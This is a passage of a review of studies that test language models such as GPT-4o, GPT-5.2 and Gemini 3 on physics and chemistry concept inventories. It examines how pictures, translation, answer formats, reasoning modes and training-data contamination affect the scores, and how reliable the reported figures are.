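Deutsch and Oca conclude that GPT-5.1 was less accurate on electricity and magnetism than on mechanics, and on the 46 items they used it was, by 19 points. But if the items are treated as samples of their subjects, the margin of error on that difference is about 22 points, so the data do not establish that the model is worse at electricity and magnetism in general.

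### Other subjects and newer models

One early result for chemistry comes from *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions* (Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt, 2023), which gave GPT-3.5 written versions of the FCI and the Chemical Concepts Inventory. Each test was run five times in the standard way and three times with a changed procedure. GPT-3.5 averaged 51% on the FCI and 55% on the chemistry test. The FCI score is close to West's 50%, although Wheeler and colleagues normally asked all the questions in a single conversation.

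They also found large differences between concepts. GPT-3.5 averaged 88% on Newton's third law but 19% on the second law, and 78% on changes of phase but 0% on solutions. In one question on solutions, someone adds water to a sugar solution and then takes a sample of the same size as before. GPT-3.5 correctly wrote that the sugar becomes less concentrated, but concluded that the sample would contain as many sugar molecules as before.

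Wheeler and colleagues give a 99% confidence interval of 0% to 0% for GPT-3.5's score of 0% on solutions. There were only three questions on solutions, and GPT-3.5 got them wrong in every run. The interval reflects the variation between runs, which was zero, and does not account for the choice of questions. The scores for the second and third laws depend on just four questions each, so they show that GPT-3.5's performance was uneven but give only a rough idea of how well it handled either law.

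*Equity in the Use of ChatGPT for the Classroom* (McGee and Sadler, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Comprehensive Assessment of Outcomes in Statistics, a test for introductory university courses, and on three other exams, to find out whether students who could not pay for GPT-4 were at a disadvantage. By the time the paper appeared, McGee and Sadler called its content obsolete because GPT-3.5 was no longer available.

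Computing has several inventories, including one for cybersecurity. Their developers designed them for human learners and did not examine language models, as Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*. Siddiq and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5-Mini, and catalogued 51 recurring misconceptions about software security, but they used other questions and tasks, so their results include no inventory score. Nobody seems to have published a recent model's score on a biology inventory.

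Physics has by far the most data. Tufino and colleagues mention a study in which Kortemeyer and others tested GPT-4o on 54 inventories in 35 languages. In the newest publication, *AI is ready, but are the students* (November 2026), Stone, Zhang and Utter gave GPT-5 the 26 items of the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics, which asks students to interpret graphs of motion. They repeated each item 60 times, each time in a new conversation. GPT-5 averaged 84%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 in an earlier study by Polverini and Gregorcic.

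GPT-5 got 15 items right every time and averaged about 62% on the other eleven. Its overall average was higher than GPT-4's, but the change varied by item. Accuracy on one item rose from 1.6% with GPT-4 to 100% with GPT-5. On another it fell from 81.6% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs among the answer options.

Stone and colleagues rightly compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 item by item, so their significance test is based on 26 differences rather than thousands of separate answers. From their figures, GPT-5's 41-point improvement has a margin of error of about 15 points. Even with this stricter method, GPT-5 is clearly better than GPT-4 at this kind of question.

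The scores in the table don't show a simple trend, because the tests and the way researchers presented them changed along with the models.

| Published | Model | Test | Items | Answers counted per item | Average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | FCI | 23, as text | 1 | 65% | West, first paper |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | FCI | 23, as text | 1 | 96% | West, first paper |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | FCI | 30, as text | 1 | 50% | West, second paper |
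| 2023 | GPT-4 | FCI | 30, as text | 1 | 93% | West, second paper |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | FCI | Full test, as text | 8 | 51% | Wheeler and colleagues |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Chemical concepts | Full test, as text | 8 | 55% | Wheeler and colleagues |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | FCI | 30, with pictures | 1 | 67% | Gao and colleagues |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | Three engineering tests | 84, with pictures | 1 | 38% to 70% | Gao and colleagues |
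| 2026 | GPT-5.1 | FCI | 20, as screenshots | 100 | 76% | Deutsch and Oca |
| 2026 | GPT-5.1 | Electricity and magnetism | 26, as screenshots | 100 | 57% | Deutsch and Oca |
| 2026 | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | Relative motion | 21, as screenshots | 30 | 73% | Tufino and colleagues |
| 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | Relative motion | 21, as screenshots | 30 | 97% | Tufino and colleagues |
| 2026 | GPT-5 | Graphs of motion | 26 | 60 | 84% | Stone and colleagues |

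As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published an inventory score for any of the leading models of late 2026. The newest model in these studies is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February. Tufino and colleagues repeated their experiment with it because Google had withdrawn the version they first tested, less than four months after releasing it.

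## How much does the score depend on the way the test is presented?

Pictures make the largest known difference. GPT-4o took the FCI in English five times, as typed text with the drawings attached. Each time, it correctly answered all 19 items that make sense without a drawing, but on the 11 items that need one, it was right 38% of the time. The language of the test can affect the score just as much if the model has to read an unfamiliar script from a screenshot. The order of the answer options affects recent models' scores much less, although most of that evidence comes from other kinds of test.

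### Items that need a picture

In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 54 physics inventories from PhysPort, in 35 languages. They made 3,662 screenshots that show the items as a student would see them on paper. They gave each screenshot to the model three times, with English instructions to explain its reasoning before choosing an option. This produced 14,022 answers. They also noted whether each item had a picture and whether a person would need the picture to find the answer.

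| Picture in the item | Right answers, all languages |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| One that only repeats the text | 79% |
| Required image | 49% |

A picture that only repeated the text made almost no difference to the score, but the score dropped when the answer depended on something in the picture. These were different items, though, and the ones that required the picture may also involve harder physics. GPT-4o's lowest score in English was 27%, on a geometrical optics test full of ray diagrams, but the published student average on that test is 18%.

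GPT-4o averaged 71% across the English versions. It averaged 85% in thermodynamics but only 35% in laboratory skills, the one subject in which it did worse than students. The laboratory score is weak evidence of a special difficulty with laboratory work. Only two of the English inventories cover the subject. One normally gives partial credit, which Kortemeyer and colleagues left out, and the published student average on the other is only 39%.

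Babayeva, Dunlap and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI*, studied only the FCI. They typed out the text, attached the drawings as separate images, and edited the items so that a model could solve each one without seeing the others. They ran the English version five times each with GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They also had GPT-4o translate the test into 53 languages and then answer the translations.

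| Model and version | 10 items without a picture | 9 items whose picture repeats the text | 11 items with a required image | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 100% | 100% | 38% | 77% |
| o1, English | 100% | 100% | 56% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, 53 translations | 98% | 98% | 36% | 75% |

GPT-4o's overall score is therefore an average of two very different results:

(19 × 1.00 + 11 × 0.38) / 30 = 0.77

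A student who scores 77% on the FCI probably has a few gaps in mechanics, but the same score from GPT-4o reflects more how many of the items depend on a drawing.

Items 6 and 7 are good evidence that GPT-4o's difficulty was not with the physics. They test the same idea, and in both the test-taker picks a ball's path from a drawing. Across the translations, GPT-4o got item 6 right 96% of the time and item 7, in which the string breaks, 4% of the time. Kortemeyer and colleagues saw the same failure in their screenshots. In 96 attempts at item 7 in 32 languages, GPT-4o chose the right path once and the same wrong path 88 times, often after a sensible explanation. Dunlap and colleagues found the same mismatch between explanation and answer in other OpenAI models. Because the error is so consistent, averaging over repeated trials can't remove this false negative.

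GPT-4o also tended to repeat its mistakes on the other inventories. When it gave three wrong answers to the same item, all three matched 53% of the time. If it had chosen at random among four wrong options, all three would have matched about 6% of the time (1/4 × 1/4).

### Misread graphs and misapplied rules

A model can choose a wrong answer because it misreads the picture or because it gets the physics wrong. To separate the two causes, Polverini and Gregorcic (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*, gave GPT-4 screenshots of the 26-item test of motion graphs that Stone and colleagues later used with GPT-5. Polverini and Gregorcic submitted each item 60 times, soon after ChatGPT began accepting pictures in October 2023. GPT-4 averaged 42%, compared with 47% for a group of 471 students.

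Polverini and Gregorcic then read half of the responses and judged the reasoning and the description of the graph separately. The reasoning was correct in 70% of them, but the description of the graph in only 31%. Among the wrong answers, 59% combined correct reasoning with a misread graph. Lenient marking probably doesn't explain the gap, because even a small slip or an incomplete statement counted as incorrect reasoning.

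Polverini and Gregorcic tested this explanation on item 4, which shows a graph of a lift's velocity and asks how far the lift travels in the first three seconds. The distance is the area under the graph. GPT-4 explained this correctly every time but got the right answer only 10% of the time. When they replaced the graph with a description in words, it was right in all 60 attempts. However, the description included the coordinates of the main points, so GPT-4 did not have to do the hardest part of reading the graph.

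Misreading an image makes a low score more misleading on some tests than on others. On the FCI, reading a drawing has little to do with understanding Newton's laws. But the graphs test is meant to measure whether people can read graphs, so a model that misreads them should score low. Some errors were also plainly about physics. Item 17 was the easiest on the graphs test for students, and 70% of them got it right. GPT-4 got it right 5% of the time and contradicted itself about constant acceleration, even though it had read the graph correctly.

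Polverini and Gregorcic went on to test other free and paid chatbots in *Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs* (2024). The division into reading and reasoning turned out to be too simple for the Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment (BEMA), which has 31 items, 30 of them with pictures. Polverini, Melin and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations*, examined GPT-4o's responses to the 14 items it found hardest, 30 for each item, and looked for three types of error:

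- Visual errors, such as a wrong description of where an object is in the picture.
- Errors in the physics, such as a wrong version of the right-hand rule, which gives the direction of the magnetic field around a current.
- Errors of coordination, in which GPT-4o described the picture correctly and stated the right rule but applied it wrongly. For example, it gave the correct direction of a wire and a correct right-hand rule, then got the direction of the field wrong.

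A response could contain more than one type. Two people judged all 420 responses independently and agreed completely on 89%.

Because of coordination errors, a failure on a picture item doesn't always mean that the model misread the picture. A written description would not help a model that already describes the picture correctly. Using the right-hand rule in three dimensions is also part of what the BEMA tests, and students have to learn to do it.

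GPT-4o still outscored the average of 12,214 students on the BEMA, but its strengths were different. On six items that require formal or mathematical reasoning, it averaged 93% and the students averaged 28%. The students outscored it on ten other items, all among the 14 that Polverini and colleagues examined.

### The same 23 items as text and as screenshots

FCI results allow a rough comparison between typed items and screenshots for models called GPT-4. West replaced the drawings with written descriptions. Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics*, let GPT-4 see the figures. The table covers the 23 items in West's first GPT-4 test.

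| Presentation | Right answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Typed, with drawings described in words | 22 of 23 | 96% |
| Screenshots | 653 of 920 | 71% |

The 25-point difference is enough to take a model from well above Hestenes and Halloun's mastery threshold of 85% to well below it. Chance variation in GPT-4's answers to the typed items probably doesn't explain the difference, since none of those answers changed when West regenerated them.

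The two studies also used different prompts and different versions of GPT-4. West used the version of March 2023, while Aldazharova and colleagues used a later one that could read images. The later version also did worse on items 29 and 30, which have no pictures and which the earlier one had answered correctly. Something other than the drawings must have lowered the score on those two items, perhaps the prompt, the version or the screenshot format itself.

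On the other hand, the comparison omits the seven items that West initially found too dependent on their drawings, and screenshots would probably lower scores most on those items. The 25-point difference is good evidence that a published FCI score means little without a description of how the researchers presented the test, but it doesn't measure the effect of the pictures alone. To measure that, researchers would have to give one version of one model the same items in both forms with the same prompt.

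### Newer models, and what they cost

Models released after GPT-4 and GPT-4o handle pictures much better. *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2025) compared models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on screenshots of 102 items from the graphs test, the BEMA, a test of quantum mechanics and a test of geometrical optics. All but two of the items require the picture, and each model answered every item ten times. The table gives some of the results and the cost of going through all the items once.

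| Model | Average | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.2% | $1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8% | $4.68 |
| o4 mini | 71.5% | $1.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.8% | $0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 62.5% | $0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.0% | $4.54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.8% | $0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | $0.40 |
| Gemma 3-4b | 21.0% | free |

Price was a poor guide to performance. Claude Opus 4 cost almost 50 times as much as GPT-4.1 mini but scored only three points higher. Scores also varied greatly with the kind of picture, even for the best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87% on the BEMA but 52% on geometrical optics, though that was the highest optics score of any model.

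On the graphs test, o3 averaged 88.5%, and Stone and colleagues later reported 84% for GPT-5. This is weak evidence that o3 reads graphs better than GPT-5, because the two studies used different procedures and the gap is about one item out of 26.

The disadvantage on picture items had shrunk by 2026 but had not disappeared. In *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education* (2026), which did not use inventory items, three models averaged 96% on physics questions in text and between 64% and 89% on questions with images. The models also misunderstood the situation in a question more often when there was an image. When the researchers supplied accurate descriptions of the images, the models corrected all their visual errors but not all of their misunderstandings. On an inventory of relative motion, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% from screenshots.

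### Language

Kortemeyer and colleagues found that scores were highest in English for 27 of the 36 inventories that also existed in another language. Finnish and French came close. The FCI had the widest range of scores, from 74% in Portuguese to 22% in Tamil and 20% in Punjabi, the score expected from random guessing. Scores on a quantum mechanics test varied much less, from 78% to 86% across its three languages.

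Items that were hard in English were usually hard in other languages too.

| Right answers in English, out of three | Right answers to the same items in other languages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 82% |

GPT-4o tended to miss the same items in translation that it missed in English. The drawings, which stay much the same in translation, can't fully explain this, because the pattern was similar on items without pictures. When GPT-4o missed one of those every time in English, it got the translations right only 16% of the time.

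The very low scores in Punjabi and Tamil need a different explanation, which may be that GPT-4o has trouble reading those scripts in screenshots. On 18 FCI items that it always got right in English, its success rate in Punjabi was only 20%. But when Babayeva and colleagues gave it a typed Punjabi version, with instructions in Punjabi, it correctly answered 16 of the 19 items that don't require an image. In Bengali, its score on the full test was 39% from screenshots and 83% from typed text.

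The most likely reason is that GPT-4o had trouble reading these scripts in a picture. Other differences may have contributed. Kortemeyer and colleagues used an earlier release of GPT-4o and existing translations, most of which they could not check for quality. In the typed version, GPT-4o read its own translation, which may have been easier for it to understand than a person's. Either way, the 20% score in Punjabi is not evidence that GPT-4o misunderstands forces.

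A mistranslation can also cause a right answer to be marked wrong. In some languages, GPT-4o translated "arithmetic sum" in two options of item 9 as "vector sum", which made a different option correct. It chose that option and lost the point under the original key. In an English version that GPT-4o had translated back from Tamil, item 30 included an instruction to ignore a strong wind, whereas the original says that a ball is hit despite one. GPT-4o ignored the force of the wind and lost the point. Checking the English back-translation doesn't catch every error. A Hindi-speaking physicist found a nonsensical term for "net force" that had been translated back into correct English.

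### The order of the options

Researchers have studied answer formats mostly on general benchmarks, not on concept inventories. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They put the right answer first in every question, then second, third and fourth, and measured the difference between each model's best and worst scores across the four positions.

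The difference averaged about 8 points across eight models when they answered directly, and about 3.5 points when Li and colleagues asked them to think step by step. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference from 15.3 points to 5.1 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Models with an extended reasoning mode showed almost no difference. The difference was often larger in other languages, and for GPT-5.2 it reached 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning.

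A difference of 3.6 points is about one item on the FCI. The effect on an ordinary test should be smaller, because the right answers are spread over several letters and a preference for one letter helps on some items and hurts on others. The preference could matter more on items where a model is undecided, including those with drawings it can't read well. Some of those items are also harder to reorder, because on seven FCI items the letters are part of the drawing and a researcher would have to redraw it.

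### When none of the options is right

Concept inventories give a model a short list of answers that normally includes the right one. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer in MMLU questions with "none of the above", which then became the correct choice. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90.1% to 60.3%. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer instead, the scores of the 28 models tested hardly changed.

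Some of the fall may come from unsuitable questions, where another option is a reasonable choice once the best one is removed. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen for these, but it agreed with people on only 72% of a sample of 200 questions. Students' scores fall too, from an average of 61% to 42% in an experiment that Tam and colleagues cite. The models' scores fell least in mathematics, probably because a model can work out the answer first and then see that it isn't on the list.

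A mistake in translating item 27 of the FCI into Thai and back left it without a correct option. GPT-4o picked the closest wrong option and didn't point out the problem.

In their 2025 comparison, Polverini and Gregorcic tried to discourage lucky guesses by letting the models answer N if they thought no option was correct. They counted N as wrong. This probably has little effect on the total score. In the 2023 study of graphs, GPT-4 failed to choose an option in 8% of its responses. Guessing among the five options each time would have raised its score by about 1.6 percentage points.

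### Choosing an answer or writing one

Removing the options makes a larger difference, at least for factual questions. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models answered questions about recent news with five options and then without any. Their average fell from 86.9% to about 70%, but their ranking stayed the same. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), however, several models changed places in the ranking when they had to write their own answers. The paper also reports that models can often choose the right option on popular benchmarks without seeing the question, because the options give the answer away. *WiCkeD* (2025) describes earlier work with the same result.

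Subtracting 16 points from an FCI score on this basis is not safe. The wrong options in these inventories come from real student mistakes, so the right option may be harder to spot by its wording alone. When Rebello and Zollman gave students FCI questions without options, about the same share answered correctly as with them. A researcher could test whether the wording gives away the answer by showing a model only the options for each FCI item and seeing whether it beats the 20% expected from guessing.

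The answer options can even lower a model's score. Polverini and colleagues marked the BEMA responses twice, first by the final letter and then by the meaning of the written answer. GPT-4o scored 59.8% by letter and 67.0% by meaning, and GPT-4 scored 50.2% and 60.7%. The usual cause of the mismatch seems to have been the layout, since many items label arrows with letters and the models matched a direction to the wrong letter. On item 20, GPT-4 always gave the right answer in words but never the right letter.

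Marking by meaning doesn't always raise the model's score. On item 4, GPT-4's score dropped by 40 points, because it had mostly chosen the correct letter by mistake. Both sets of marks come from responses to the full multiple-choice item, so they don't show what the models would have written without seeing the options.

### A bare letter or worked reasoning

Most researchers let the model explain its answer, though Deutsch and Oca did not. The clearest evidence from inventories that this matters comes from Tufino and colleagues, who saw GPT-5.2's score rise by about 13 points when they switched on its reasoning.

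In Polverini and Gregorcic's comparison of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only 4.3 points overall from its reasoning mode, with a gain of 8.4 points on quantum mechanics and just one point on geometrical optics. But with the mode off, it still wrote about 1,200 tokens per item in its visible answer, compared with about 700 when the mode was on. It was probably doing some of the same reasoning in the visible answer, so the small gain doesn't show that the model would have scored nearly as well if it had answered with only a letter.

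More reasoning doesn't reliably make up for a misread drawing. In the English FCI runs by Babayeva and colleagues, o1 got item 19 right in all five attempts, while GPT-4o, which had no separate reasoning mode, always got it wrong. On items 7, 14 and 21, which also require the drawing, both models were wrong every time.

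## Does the score hold up on questions the model cannot have seen?

Recent models also do well on new conceptual questions. The best evidence comes from a 21-item inventory on relative motion that was still unpublished when researchers gave it to three models. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 physics students. The models almost certainly hadn't memorised the answers, but they had been trained on many similar problems. Experiments that alter known questions or invent new laws of physics suggest that this familiarity still affects their performance in some cases.

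### What contamination does to a score

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can let a model give the right letter without working anything out. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the items and can solve a share p of the rest. Then

score = m + (1 − m) × p

A model that can solve 60% of the FCI by itself and has memorised half of the answers scores 80%, the same as a model that can solve 80% and has memorised nothing.

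Memorised answers are only part of the problem. A model could get the item about the truck and the car right in any of these ways:

- It recalls the item, because it has seen the question together with the answer.
- It recognises a familiar type of problem. Physics texts contain many collisions between unequal vehicles, and the answer is nearly always "equal forces".
- It applies Newton's third law to the case in front of it.

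If a model only recalls the item, new wording may be enough to make it fail. If it recognises the type of question, it will still answer correctly when the vehicles are changed to a bus and a bicycle, but it may also answer "equal" when asked which vehicle's velocity changes faster. A model that applies the law gets both questions right. Most available tests rule out recall much better than recognition.

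### Why the early assurances no longer suffice

GPT-3.5 got 18 of the 30 FCI items right in January 2023. Gerd Kortemeyer wrote in *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023) that he immediately suspected its training had included the test, which is very popular.

West thought it unlikely that ChatGPT had learned the FCI's answers from its training text. Teachers try to keep the test off the open web, and most of the copies he found were behind passwords or paywalls. Many were scans or pages with handwritten notes, which the programs that collect text from the web could not read. Websites that had the answers usually kept them apart from the questions, so a model had no obvious way to match the two. He also searched the index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied much of ChatGPT's training text, and did not find the handful of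 sites he considered most likely to have solutions.

In his second paper, West changed irrelevant details in some of the items, so that a boy throwing a steel ball became a girl tossing a rock. GPT-4's answers hardly changed. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 did not depend on the exact wording, but a model that recognises the type of problem would also pass this check.

These reasons were good in 2023 but are weak now. West could check only the sites he knew about, and OpenAI kept the details of its training data secret. Scans offer little protection now that models can read images. West also reproduced several FCI items in papers that are free online, and in one he explained the right answer to a version of the broken-string question. Tufino and colleagues consider it plausible that newer models have trained on the FCI, since people have reproduced its questions and answers online for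 decades.

Developers can filter known test questions out of their training data, but the usual filters look for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained open models on reworded test questions and found that scores rose even on other questions from the same benchmark, though not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, the reworded questions raised scores about as much as exact copies, or more. Training on items that were only similar gave no such gain. If this applies to the FCI, a model trained on paraphrased items could also do better on new questions in the same style. A separate inventory is therefore a safer check than a few new FCI questions.

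*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that finding a question online doesn't prove that a model has memorised it. Some known failures suggest that models haven't memorised the answers. For example, GPT-4o almost never chose the right path for the ball on a broken string, so it was not reproducing an answer key for that item.

### An inventory that was not yet public

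Tufino and colleagues used the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, which researchers at the University of Trento had recently developed using the standard procedure for such tests. It covers reference frames, how velocities combine when the observer is moving, and how objects behave in free fall. Three of the five people who tested the models had also helped to develop the inventory.

The models answered the questions between 20 December 2025 and 10 January 2026, before any question or answer had appeared online. Each model received a screenshot of each item 30 times, with a prompt to describe the picture, reason about the physics and then choose a letter. This produced 1,890 answers in all. The 267 students had taken the test in Italian after a first-year physics course, while the models got an English translation.

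All three models were right almost every time on 11 of the 21 items, including some that students found hard. Only 30% of the students got item 11 right, but the models never missed it. The models' accuracy varied much more on the other 10 items. The table gives results for some of the items.

| Item | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, medium effort | GPT-5.2, high effort | Students |
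|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, a drone seen from a boat | 93% | 40% | 0% | 7% | 13% | 84% |
| 6, a falling apple seen from an accelerating train | 100% | 100% | 87% | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| 15, water in a sliding container, no friction | 100% | 100% | 7% | 60% | 90% | 21% |
| 16, the same with friction | 57% | 33% | 3% | 23% | 13% | 39% |
| 17, a pendulum in free fall | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
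| 20 | 93% | 13% | 10% | 63% | 50% | 53% |
| All 21 items | 97% | 89% | 73% | 85% | 86% | 62% |

The averages are less precise than one might expect from 630 answers per model. If each item counts as one observation, the margin of error is about 4 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 11 for Gemini 3 Pro and 16 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. The comparison between the models is also uneven because the Gemini models had reasoning on.

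Tufino and colleagues repeated the test with the Gemini models at the temperature Google recommends. On the 20 items with a single right answer, Flash's average fell only slightly, from 97% to 96%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the repeat, averaged 93%, compared with 88% for the older version. The newer version rose from 13% to 100% on item 20 but fell from 40% to 17% on item 4. A new version of a model can evidently improve overall and still get worse at a particular question.

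### The drone, the water and one unlucky word

In item 4, Alice is on a moving boat while a drone flies at right angles to the boat's course. The question is how fast the drone moves from Alice's point of view. If d is the drone's speed, b the boat's speed and θ the angle between their directions, then

speed seen from the boat = √(d² + b² − 2db cos θ)

At a right angle, cos θ is zero, so the result is always greater than d and the question can be answered without numbers. Eighty-four percent of the students chose the right answer. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that the speed could not be determined without the values.

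GPT-5.2 had misread the drawing, which is in perspective. The drone's path looks diagonal on the page, and the model took the drone to be flying partly in the boat's direction. In that case the answer would depend on the speeds. If the drone flew at 4 metres per second, at 45 degrees to the boat's direction, Alice would measure its speed as about 2.8 metres per second from a boat moving at 3, and about 5.9 from a boat moving at 8. GPT-5.2 gave the right answer to the question it had described, so its zero on this item is a false negative. Gemini 3 Pro often misread the drawing in the same way, and sometimes added the assumption that boats are slower than drones.

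Item 16 was the only one on which all three models did poorly. A container of water slides down a slope, and the test-taker must pick the drawing that shows the water's surface correctly. Without friction, as in item 15, the surface settles parallel to the slope. With friction, the container speeds up less, and the surface lies between parallel and level. On a slope of 30 degrees with a friction coefficient of 0.3, it tilts about 13 degrees from level. All of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers came from misreading the drawings, which show tilted surfaces in perspective.

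GPT-5.2 got item 16 right once with reasoning off, but that was a false positive. It concluded that the surface would be steeper than the slope, which is impossible, then misread the options and chose the correct one.

GPT-5.2 did badly on item 1 because of one word in the English translation. The item is about a body's acceleration in a reference frame that moves with it, which is zero because the body stays at rest in that frame. When the translation called the frame "comoving", GPT-5.2 got the item right once in 30 attempts. It often took "comoving" to mean that the frame matches the body's velocity only at one instant, as the word does in some treatments of special relativity. When Tufino and colleagues replaced the word with "attached", GPT-5.2 was right 80% of the time. Both Gemini models were always right with either word.

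The 73% average uses the new wording. With the earlier word, it would have been about 70%. The change is easy to defend because the Italian original lacks the second meaning, but Tufino and colleagues made it only after seeing the model fail.

### How much more reasoning helped

Turning on reasoning helped GPT-5.2 much more on some items than on others. With reasoning, it solved the pendulum item every time but still nearly always failed the drone item. On a few items, more reasoning effort lowered accuracy. The score on item 20 rose from 10% to 63% at medium effort, then fell to 50% at high effort.

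Tufino and colleagues looked for the causes of the errors by checking every response, right or wrong, for mistakes in reading the picture, in the physics and in matching the answer to the reasoning. Two of the researchers independently checked the same 180 responses and disagreed on two of them. One person then checked the rest.

Gemini 3 Flash made no physics errors. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 gave 168 wrong answers, 114 of them on items 4, 15, 16 and 20, where misread pictures were the main cause. It also made physics errors. In 12 of its 30 responses to the pendulum item, it inferred that the circular motion could not continue in free fall and that the path was therefore a straight line, and it selected "parabolic" as the closest option.

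Tufino and colleagues conclude that more reasoning corrects faulty physics but can't make up for a misread picture. Their results for item 4 support this, but their results for item 15 do not. They attributed most of GPT-5.2's failures on item 15 to misreading, yet its score rose from 7% to 90% with more reasoning. Either the model used the extra reasoning to re-examine the picture, or some of these errors were not purely visual. The written responses are not enough to tell which, because they show only how the model described the picture.

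### Wrong answers compared with students'

GPT-5.2's wrong answers had little in common with the students'. With reasoning off, it made at least one mistake on 11 items, and on four of these its most common wrong answer matched the students'. This is roughly what chance would give with three or four wrong options per item. Those four items account for only 18 of its 168 wrong answers. On the drone item, it always answered that the speed could not be determined, while most students who got the item wrong chose a different option.

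The models also stuck to one wrong option more than the students did. Tufino and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when every answer is the same and rises as the answers spread out:

H = −sum of p × log₂(p) over the options

Here p is the share of answers that went to a given option, and H is the entropy. On the drone item, H is 0 for GPT-5.2, which always chose the same letter, and about 1.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, whose answers split 40%, 40% and 20% across three options. Across the 21 items, all three models had significantly lower entropy than the students.

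That difference is less informative than it looks, because running one model 30 times is more like testing one student 30 times than testing 30 students, and a single student would probably also repeat a favourite mistake. The models and students also differed in which wrong options they chose, which is better evidence that their errors have different causes.

The study is strong evidence that memorisation alone doesn't explain models' high scores on concept inventories. But it can't show how a model would handle unfamiliar physics. Although the questions and drawings were new, as Tufino and colleagues acknowledge, the physics is standard textbook material, and models have surely met similar problems.

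### New versions of FCI questions

A more direct check is to rewrite the FCI's items as isomorphic items, which are new questions that test the same concepts in different settings. Item 1 is about which of two metal balls falls faster from a roof when one weighs twice as much as the other. An isomorphic version might have a full and an empty suitcase fall from a balcony.

In *Whither A.I. tutors in physics?*, Reid and Galloway of the University of Edinburgh asked two models each question on the original FCI ten times. GPT-4o scored 69%, the same as in the multilingual study by Kortemeyer and colleagues, and GPT-5.2 scored 86%. Reid and Galloway then wrote isomorphic versions of items 1, 13, 25, 29 and 30, which need no diagram. They concluded that the models were almost flawless on basic introductory physics.

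Five items are too few to reveal a modest effect of memorisation, since failing one of them completely would change the average by 20 points. The test also uses only items without diagrams, the part of the FCI on which models score highest.

Reid and Galloway also asked the models to rate their confidence. Sometimes a model reported 99% confidence on a question it got wrong every time. A teacher therefore can't rely on the stated confidence to find the few questions that an otherwise good model gets wrong.

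GPT-5.2 scored 86% on both the FCI and the unpublished inventory, but this does not show that contamination adds nothing to its FCI score. The tests differ in difficulty and in how many of their items depend on a drawing, so the match may be a coincidence.

Fair isomorphic items are hard to write. In *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, Wu and Ismaili (2026) had an AI system produce new versions of 13 multiple-choice questions from a mechanics course. They examined all 247 results and found that 95% kept the original physics, but only 59% kept the logic of the distractors. Among the conceptual questions, only 76% were solvable as written. One new question asked for the distance to a point 4 units east and 7 units north, which is √65, or about 8.06. The options were 11, 8, 7 and "none of the above", and the system marked "none of the above" as correct,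 so a model that reasonably rounded to 8 would lose the point.

Wu and Ismaili add that two problems are isomorphic only to an expert. Beginners pay more attention to the setting and may find one version much harder than the other. Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, giving each of more than 200 students one randomly chosen version of a problem. In 11 of 15 sets, the versions did not differ significantly in difficulty. That count may be too high, because few students saw any one version. One set had 48 versions for 242 students, about five per version, so the study could have detected only large differences.

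If a model does worse on a new version, the new version may simply be harder. The best way to find out is to give both versions to students as well.

### What happens when researchers alter a known question

Several groups have altered questions from other tests and measured the change in the score. In *ABench-Physics* (2025), changing the numbers in physics problems lowered the accuracy of four models by 22.5% on average. Part of that drop may come from the scoring rather than from memorised solutions. According to a later paper by Dong Zhang, a model had to solve every variant of a problem to get credit. A model that solves each variant 90% of the time would solve three in a row only 73% of the time, even if it had memorised nothing. The result is also limited to models from 2025, and FCI questions have no numbers to change.

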